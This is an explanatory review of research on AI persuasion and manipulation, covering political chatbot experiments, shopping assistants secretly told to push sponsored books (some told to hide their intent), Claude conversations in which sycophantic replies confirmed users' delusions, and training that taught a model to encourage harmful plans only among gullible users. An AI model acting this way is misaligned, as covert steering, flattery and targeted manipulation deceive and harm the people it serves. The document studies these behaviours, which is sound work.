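Training a model for persuasion would probably have helped less. In the levers study, choosing the most persuasive of several replies made two open-weight models about a third more persuasive. The same gain here would raise the effect from 0.034 SD to 0.045 SD. A model trained to find more openings might gain more, though nobody has tested that.

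Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, which may have put them on guard. They had used the chatbot for only a month when the arguments began, and a product people have relied on for years might have more influence. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. They therefore could not measure how long the effect lasted.

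Even a small effect could do harm. The estimate for the $1,500 question was 1 percentage point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7. A shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections, and the experiment does not rule out one that large. But the chatbot argued against each person's own view, whereas an owner with a cause would use it to push everyone the same way. The owner could gain votes only from people who were not already on its side, so the shift across the whole electorate would be smaller than the shift among those people.

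The overstatement is therefore clearest for politics in a general-purpose chatbot. It would be smaller for subjects users raise themselves, such as which product to buy.

### The missing effects in the real world

The experiment bears on a dispute about why AI is so persuasive in the laboratory but has so little visible effect outside it. Tadepalli finds no sign of an effect in the November 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and about 90% of that came from Republicans, who lost heavily. He argues that if AI messages had been winning people over late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

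This evidence is weaker than it looks. An AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message, while the striking laboratory results come from conversations. An election result also reflects so many influences that nobody could detect a one-point effect, particularly when the polls were off by four points. The midterms are still evidence against AI persuasion swinging elections by large margins, the possibility that alarms people most.

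Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns. In OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many had AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it may have missed more skilful ones. Still, a lack of readers is what one would expect if attention is the scarce resource, as both Tadepalli and Simon believe.

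The eight-week experiment supports them only in part. Users had 65 conversations each with the chatbot and gave it far more attention than any campaign gets, but its arguments only slightly changed the views of those who encountered them.

Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests can also understate what AI can do. In the secret Zurich experiment on Reddit, accounts running on GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Linch notes that when OpenAI had people rate the same model's arguments against human arguments like those on the forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two figures use different measures, and the Reddit accounts used false identities, which a laboratory would not allow but a dishonest campaign might use.

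None of these tests would detect a slow erosion of trust in institutions, which Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, considers a more serious harm.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Text messaging gave campaigns the closest equivalent to a laboratory conversation with a chatbot. Typically, a person writes the first message and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies that sell this service, builds its chatbots from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The campaign is the operator, and voters who know they are texting with a candidate's chatbot can expect it to take the candidate's side.

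Voters do not always know that a chatbot is texting them. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that a virtual assistant is writing, but many states have no such rule, and the companies that provide the chatbots say their clients prefer not to advertise their use. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes a critic who runs a conventional texting firm and considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. Another critic worries that people will trick a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

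The practice spread anyway, even to candidates who dislike AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who wanted to block data centres that lacked local support but used AI chatbots to text voters. He saw them as a way to make people feel heard. The chatbots also record what voters care about, so a campaign can find them worth the money even if they don't persuade anyone.

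Estimates of how many people reply vary a lot. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both rates can be right if the firm texted the same people several times. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of voters replied.

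These rates and the laboratory results give a rough estimate of what such a campaign could achieve. Of 1,000 people who get a text, 50 to 100 would reply at Vector's rates, and 5 to 20 would have a long exchange. If the chatbot persuaded 21% of those, as the overt conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain one to four supporters. With a reply rate of 1.7%, it would gain less than one. Even these estimates are high, because people have firmer views about candidates than about basic income, and those who answer a candidate's texts may already be supporters.

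Ordinary campaign texts have effects of a similar size. In the 2018 midterms, they brought out 2.5 more voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News. A very persuasive chatbot may therefore add little to a channel most people ignore.

People are also reluctant to talk politics with a machine outside texting. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

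### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026), an audit, found persuasive techniques in almost all of chatbots' replies to everyday questions, although nobody had asked them to persuade. This seems to contradict the earlier claims of rarity.

The audit began with 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. The researchers turned each post into a one-sentence question and had an AI model play the user in 15 different styles, such as argumentative or emotional. They ran each conversation with five chatbots, once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2). Another AI model then labelled each reply using a list of 40 techniques.

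Chatbots given minimal instructions used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Appeals to logic were the most common technique in the chatbots' replies, appearing in 68.9% of them and in 22.6% of the human comments.

The list of persuasion techniques is so broad that it is hard to give useful advice without using one. If someone with depression asks for help and the chatbot mentions that more than 20 million American adults have experienced it, that counts as social proof. Citing the rising demand for counselling counts as persuasion by evidence, and encouraging the user to think the matter over is also on the list.

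Length also inflates the figure. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing a technique, a five-sentence comment would contain at least one 41% of the time and a twenty-sentence reply 88% of the time, even though both used techniques at the same rate per sentence.

The audit and the eight-week experiment therefore measured different things. Poungpeth and colleagues counted persuasion techniques in simulated conversations, where there were no human opinions to change, and they point out that using a technique does not make a message persuasive. Velez and colleagues counted arguments for one side of one policy and measured people's opinions afterwards. The two counts can differ for the same chatbot, because it can appeal to logic in every reply without mentioning basic income.

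The audit is more useful for comparing chatbots. Alibaba's Qwen3 relied more on encouragement and positive emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. The subject and the model affected the mix of techniques much more than the simulated user's style, which made little difference. When the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, appeals to logic became somewhat more common, but encouragement to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to under 4%. A similar sudden drop could be a warning sign that an operator has changed a chatbot's purpose.

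It is still unknown whether a chatbot's everyday reasoning and framing change people's opinions over time. The eight-week experiment could not measure this because its control group also talked to a chatbot that gave reasons and chose what to emphasise. Subtracting that group's change therefore removed any such influence from the result. Measuring it would require a group that used no chatbot for the same eight weeks.

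## A shopping assistant paid to favour some products

A shopping assistant can start promoting products immediately, because shoppers begin by asking what to choose, and many have no firm preference. A chatbot that secretly promotes a policy may wait weeks for a user to mention jobs or taxes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far an assistant can steer shoppers towards a sponsor's products.

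### Five ways to sell a book

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. They expected to receive the book, but because of logistical problems the researchers later paid them its price instead. Each shopper who had an assistant used one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

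Each time an assistant searched the catalogue, it got five books that fitted the request, and software marked one of them, chosen at random, as sponsored. On average, sponsored books therefore suited shoppers as well as the others did, and people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

There were five groups of about 400 people:

| Group | What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average score for identifying promoted books |
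|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search page with sponsored books at the top of the results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | An assistant that showed the sponsored book first, with its ordinary description | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | An assistant with secret instructions to talk shoppers into the sponsored book | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labels and a warning | A persuasive assistant, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
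| Concealed intent | A persuasive assistant with instructions to be too subtle for shoppers to notice | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, and the rise from 22.4% to 26.8% could be chance. Persuasion made a large difference. Chat placement is the best baseline for it, because those shoppers used the same interface. Per 1,000 shoppers, active persuasion redirected

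612 − 268 = 344 choices

to sponsored books, and persuasion with concealed intent redirected 407 − 268 = 139.

The researchers ran the first three groups in January and the last two in February, so they did not randomly assign people to get the same persuasion with or without labels. This makes comparisons between the two months somewhat less reliable.

Under active persuasion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. The differences between models were not statistically significant, but the experiment had only about 80 people per model and could have missed fairly large differences.

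### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues had three other AI models label the tactics in each book description, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Under active persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The assistants also more often linked sponsored books to the shopper's own tastes (by 65 points) and made claims about how those books had been received that could not be verified from the catalogue (by 43 points). Outright false claims were rare.

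The assistants attached caveats or warnings to the other books more often (by 55 percentage points), gave them flat descriptions more often (by 42 points), and wrote an average of 67 fewer words about each one.

This neglect predicted shoppers' choices better than the praise did. Shoppers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to all the other books but not to the sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Praise was so common that the analysis could not isolate its effect. These are correlations, and shoppers who were easy to persuade may have talked in ways that invited certain tactics.

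The most persuasive political chatbots gave many facts. Here, the descriptions of sponsored books were less analytical in style than the others, perhaps because few facts can show which novel someone will enjoy.

When told to hide their intent, the assistants treated the books more evenly. The difference in length fell from 67 words to 29, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Changes in tactics and style like these statistically account for over 90% of the drop in persuasion. To avoid suspicion, the assistants had to describe competing books more fairly, which reduced the sponsor's sales.

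Concealment reduced persuasion and suspicion by roughly the same proportion, as secrecy had in the eight-week political experiment. Compared with chat placement, active persuasion redirected about three choices for each additional person who noticed bias (344 ÷ 116). Concealed persuasion redirected about three and a half (139 ÷ 39), but that figure is very uncertain because so few additional people noticed bias.

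### What shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, shoppers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who noticed bias were asked which books the assistant or search page seemed to favour. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Under active persuasion, the average score was only 17.9%, mainly because most people noticed no bias. The 22.3% who reported bias were usually right about its target and scored 80% on average.

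Some people report bias whatever happens. In the search group, 11.7% reported it, but the books they named were sponsored only 24% of the time, little better than guessing. The 14.6% reporting rate under concealed persuasion is therefore hard to distinguish from this background rate, even though the assistant was redirecting about one choice in seven.

### What the $1 offer shows about harm

The researchers then offered each shopper a choice between keeping the book and taking $1. About 33% of the search group kept the book, compared with 30% of the chat placement group and about 38% of each of the three groups with a persuasive assistant. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers next explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book barely changed in the search group, but fell by 3 points in the chat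 placement group and by about 5 points in each persuasion group.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created real conviction, since people who had been steered valued their books at least as much as everyone else and mostly kept them after learning the truth. The five-point drop is larger as a share of the people who had a book to give up. About 152 people in the active persuasion group had kept theirs, and 26 of them, or one in six, now took the dollar, compared with 10 out of about 133, or one in thirteen, in the search group. Some people may have taken the dollar because the deception annoyed them rather than because they wanted the book less.

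The offer reveals harm only when someone ends up with a book they value at less than a dollar. Suppose a shopper would value the best book on the list at $6, but the assistant talks her into a sponsored one she values at $2. She would turn down the dollar for either book, so the test records no harm, although she is $4 worse off. To detect that loss, the researchers would have had to let people exchange the sponsored book for one of the others.

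Nearly two-thirds of the shoppers preferred $1 to a book that typically sold for $7, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2 instead of the book. People who care so little about a prize have little reason to resist a recommendation. They might examine a laptop or a loan much more closely, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to expensive purchases.

Two other features of the experiment probably made the persuasion less harmful than it would be in a real shop. Shoppers spent none of their own money, so the assistant could not lead them to overpay. The sponsored books were also a random selection, so they were as good as the rest on average, whereas a real shop has most reason to promote the products that earn it the most. A real advertiser could match products to shoppers' tastes, which might make the persuasion stronger but leave some shoppers happier with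 what they bought.

### Why "Sponsored" labels did little

The researchers warned one group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". More than half of that group still chose a sponsored book. The share was 5.7 points lower than with unlabelled persuasion, but the difference could be chance (the 95% range runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise). Labels may help a little, but even a 15-point fall would leave 46% of shoppers choosing a sponsored book, far more than the 26.8% with chat placement.

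One likely reason is that a label marks only one book, while the assistant persuades through its descriptions of all five. A shopper who distrusts the praise for the sponsored book may still believe the assistant when it says an unlabelled one starts slowly. The assistants also used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the advice they were getting, which would explain why only 39.9% reported any bias after an explicit warning. However, some shoppers may have understood the labels but not thought of openly declared promotion as "bias", in which case the figure understates how many knew what was happening. Learning the full story afterwards put people off their books as much in this group as in the groups without labels, which suggests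 that they learned something they had not learned from the labels.

Warnings have worked better in some experiments on political persuasion, so the failure may be particular to shopping or to these labels.

Shoppers may get fewer sponsored recommendations if they ask for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models whose instructions nudged them towards sponsored products. When the user's message asked for one, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. A table has the same columns for every product, which leaves less room to praise one and dismiss another. But the assistant still chooses which products to include, and users have to suspect a slant before they think of asking for a table. The test also didn't measure what people bought.

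### Advertisements beside the answer

The advertisements that ChatGPT users saw in 2026 worked differently from the persuasion in the experiment. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a labelled advertisement appears below the reply, separate software selects it, and by default the chatbot cannot see it. A user can skip the advertisement and still read the same answer.

When the assistant itself does the selling, shoppers cannot skip the promotion as they could a separate advertisement. The same assistant recommends a product, gives reasons for it and raises doubts about the alternatives, and it can use whatever the shopper has just said. An advertisement below the reply cannot change how the assistant describes a competitor.

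The experiment therefore does not estimate the effect of ChatGPT's advertisements. The closest condition it tested was chat placement, which had little effect, but even there the sponsored book was one of the assistant's own recommendations.

Keeping the two apart is a choice by the company, because combining them is technically easy. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) outlines one method:

1. The user sends a question.
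2. The model requests sponsored content, chosen to fit the question and the user's preferences, while it gathers other information.
3. The model writes one reply that combines the sponsored and unsponsored material, with any required disclaimers.
4. Software classifies the user's response as acceptance, neutrality or rejection, and the developer uses this to train the model.

Researchers have tried training models on successful political conversations. The fourth step is similar, except that the company would collect its data from ordinary use.

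Advertisements beside the answer can also draw on private conversations. OpenAI selects them partly by what the user is currently discussing, even if personalisation is off. If it is on, OpenAI also uses past chats and stored memories. Advertisers do not see the conversations.

### Which chatbots carried advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Whether an adult sees them depends on the plan:

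| ChatGPT plan | Advertisements | How to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Accept fewer messages and lose some tools, or pay for Plus or Pro |
| Go, a low-cost paid plan | Yes | Pay more for Plus or Pro, or return to Free and accept its ad-free limits |
| Plus and Pro | No | Not needed |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | Not needed |

The ad-free version of the Free plan may not include image generation or deep research, a tool that writes long reports from many sources. Go subscribers pay but still see advertisements, because their plan has no ad-free version.

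Other companies did this before OpenAI. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements. Google began showing advertisements in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements and mocked OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial, as MacRumors (2026) reported.

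OpenAI promises "answer independence" in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), meaning that ads do not influence what the chatbot writes. According to its help pages, advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" replies. The company also excludes political ads and keeps all ads away from conversations about politics, personal health or mental health. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers cannot get ChatGPT to persuade users the way the assistant in the shopping experiment did.

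Outsiders cannot check much of this, and OpenAI has changed its mind about advertising before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort". By the end of August 2026, ads were earning the company money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so it now has advertisers it would not want to lose.

Researchers could test the promise from outside by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week and counting how often it recommends each company before and after that company starts advertising. If recommendations rose only for the new advertisers, that would be a warning sign. It wouldn't be proof, because a company that starts a campaign may also be launching a better product or getting more press. Comparing a Free account with a Plus account would be less informative, since the two plans may use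 different models.

If the company favoured some products in its answers, Plus subscribers would be no better at detecting it than anyone else.

### Whether less wealthy users are more exposed

People who cannot afford Plus must either see advertisements or accept a more limited chatbot, so in this respect protection depends on money. But poorer people may not see many more advertisements than richer people, because hardly anyone pays. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. The people who see advertisements must therefore include many well-off people.

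An invented example shows how little the split between plans might matter for the average user. Suppose 98% of poorer users and 90% of richer users have a plan with advertisements, and everyone on those plans sees 20 a week. The weekly averages are

0.98 × 20 = 19.6 for poorer users and 0.90 × 20 = 18 for richer users,

a difference of less than 10%. Yet richer users are five times as likely to have escaped advertisements altogether (10% against 2%). Both comparisons are correct, and a company could quote the first while its critics quote the second.

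Jobs and education probably widen the gap. Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts show no advertisements, so an office worker or a student may avoid ads without paying themselves, while a cleaner or a delivery driver is less likely to have such an account.

ChatGPT's advertisements came first to the United States, then to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, presumably because advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend. They reached Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam only in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. Users in poorer countries therefore had several more months without advertisements, but a subscription that avoids them is harder to afford on a typical income there unless OpenAI sets a much lower local price.

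Wealthier users may be steered more by the assistant's answers. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports 325,000 experiments with 13 models acting as personal shopping agents. The models inferred users' wealth from other personal information and changed their recommendations accordingly, without being told to. In most cases they overrode the user's preferences to recommend more expensive products to wealthier people. Hiding individual details did not prevent this, because other information still revealed the user's wealth. But spending an unnecessary $100 does less damage to a rich household than to a poor one, so the users who are steered most are not necessarily harmed most.

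To settle the question, researchers would need three kinds of data: the share of people in each income group on each plan, the number of advertisements they see, and how much those advertisements change what they buy. OpenAI could collect all three. It knows each user's plan and could ask a sample about their income. *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (Kitson, 2026) describes software that OpenAI gives advertisers to track what people do after seeing an advertisement. If OpenAI withheld advertisements from a random group of Free users for a few months, it could compare their purchases with everyone else's at each level of income. The shopping experiment cannot show differences by income because the researchers asked participants about their age, gender and education but not their income.

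## Signs of vulnerability in 1.5 million Claude conversations

A bereavement or breakup can leave someone easy to influence in the weeks that follow, even if they pay for an ad-free chatbot. Such crises are temporary, unlike traits such as age and education, and people often take them to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of vulnerability and harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

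The researchers looked for conversations in which a user deferred to Claude and Claude went along with it. They did not run an experiment or instruct Claude to persuade anyone.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues call people *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, although she cares more about nature. Or she could ask it to write her public comment, then submit the comment even though it misstates her view.

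A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* harm, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates a risk even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

An AI model rated each kind of potential harm as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates come from the paper and from a summary by Anthropic:

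| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgements handed over | The user systematically relies on the chatbot to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions handed over | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the chatbot | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

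The researchers counted harm as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual harm from distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned and said "it wasn't me".

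By these figures, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs also had signs of actual harm, compared with about one in fifty for distorted actions. Both shares are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. They found no actual harm from distorted value judgements, but people can adopt someone else's values without noticing.

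### How an AI rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers left the reading to software:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.
3. Opus also summarised what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and the researchers studied descriptions of the groups.

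The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones on 50 conversations. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for broad comparisons but a weak basis for counting rare events. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations as severe, about 550 of those 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations would probably have missed the problem. The first filter errs toward undercounting. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

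To show what such low rates could mean in practice, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, and

100,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 300,000 conversations with signs of severe vulnerability.

They consider 100 million a cautious figure, given how many people use ChatGPT alone. But the calculation assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the risk was very low, so the risk might be much higher with a chatbot that people use mainly for company or advice. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and one person in a crisis may have many conversations in a day.

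### Four conditions that go with greater risk

The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, conditions that are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely.

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An acute crisis, such as abuse or suicidal thoughts, that badly impairs the user's judgement | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
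| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to the chatbot's judgement completely | 1 in 3,900 |

The most common problems among vulnerable users were ones such as isolation or a failing relationship, and mental health problems were the second most common. People in distress may find it harder to weigh advice critically. Most of the vulnerable users had some human support, but it had gaps.

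Users attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and some as a romantic partner. The researchers suggest that these users might put pleasing the chatbot ahead of their own interests. Users who relied heavily on Claude asked it about even the smallest decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of them had lost or rejected other sources of support.

Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master" and asked its permission. The rate for this factor is especially doubtful because the classifier mistakenly included conversations in which users demanded that Claude call *them* "Master", the second most common pattern among those it flagged.

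Potential harm and signs of actual harm generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links to actual harm. The scoring rules probably account for part of this pattern. Under these rules, Opus had to rate false reassurance as more severe in high-stakes cases, which included mental health crises. Reliance also overlaps with handing over actions, since someone who cannot decide anything without the chatbot would score highly on both.

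The study also had no control group. Without Claude, a lonely person who believes the neighbours are spying on him might have found encouragement on an internet forum, or a friend might have talked him out of it. The study cannot show which is more likely, or whether vulnerability itself made Claude's replies more harmful.

More deference is not always worse. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before independence for someone in immediate danger, so firm instructions to call for help may be right.

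These conditions also affect how many chances a chatbot has to influence someone. The covert political chatbot raised its subject in only about two conversations per person in eight weeks, while a user who asks Claude what to do before every decision gives it dozens of chances a day. Anthropic stresses that the users in its data actively sought this guidance and usually accepted it with little resistance. An owner or operator with something to sell would find it much easier to influence such a user than someone who asks only for recipes.

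### Where the risk was highest

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential harm, at about 8%. Society and culture followed at about 5%, as did healthcare and wellness. The rate for software development was below 1%.

Conversations about relationships can distort users' beliefs because users ask about things the chatbot cannot know. Other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs. After hearing one side of a quarrel, Claude sometimes called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote complete romantic messages for users, including emojis, and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them.

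Claude distorted users' beliefs most often through *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and less often by inventing things. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and users built larger theories on each confirmation. Conversations about beliefs usually escalated in this way, while those about values and actions were more often stable, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts or scripts.

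### A rise in 2025 with no clear cause

Anthropic keeps most conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend over time in conversations that users had rated. Giving a Claude reply a thumbs up or thumbs down sends the conversation to Anthropic. The researchers analysed 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

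The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Personal subjects also became more common, but the risk rose within those subjects too.

Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, if better models made fewer coding mistakes, fewer people would have complained about code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of rated conversations even if they hadn't changed. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next, which counts against the simple explanation that Claude flattered users more.

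### Why approval is a poor warning signal

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential harm, across all three kinds of harm.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Ratings were also lower for value judgements, although the researchers had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier for that category. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would be most likely to miss the cases that users could not recognise.

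Timing may explain some of the higher approval. The share of Claude's ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the riskier conversations were more common in the later months. From June 2025 onwards, about 83% of all ratings were positive. If every risky conversation had come from those months, their approval rate would have been about three points above the overall average even if users liked them no more than other conversations.

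People also rated whole conversations and never saw a less risky version for comparison. Research by Cheng and colleagues provides better evidence that users like agreement. Ghosh and colleagues report that people in that research trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots, which also left them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

### How training can turn approval into agreement

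Approval affects later conversations too, because companies use it in post-training. People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot can become more agreeable even if no one at the company wants it to.

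Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this training.) Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share *p* of the model's possible replies agree with it. For gentle training, the change in that share is roughly

*β* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

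where *β* is how strongly the training pushes the model towards high rewards. With invented values of *p* = 0.3, *β* = 0.4 and a reward gap of 0.5, the share of agreeing replies rises by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.042, from 30% to about 34%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, the rise would be just 0.2 points, because training of this kind amplifies what a model already does. If correcting the user earned the higher reward, the same training would reduce agreement.

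Shapira and colleagues found in computer experiments that rewards were often higher for agreement, which made models more sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

Something similar probably happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

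Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the old model on 28 April. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

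To test Anthropic's own reward model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest did not greatly change how common harmful replies were, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor offered real protection against it.

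One example in the paper shows how mild a supposedly harmful reply can be. A tired, hungry user with a report due that day asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Two replies give nearly the same advice: eat something, then return to the report. The first gives orders, while the second ends by leaving the choice to the user. The classifier labeled the first as disempowering, and the reward model scored it far higher (0.84 against −0.14). Many people in that position would also reasonably prefer it. So users may like "riskier" conversations partly because they like clear answers.

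### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a chatbot on user approval can produce a model that behaves badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. Such a model is harder to catch than one that flatters everyone.

Researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Most rated it highly for sensible advice, but a minority, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves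 and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.
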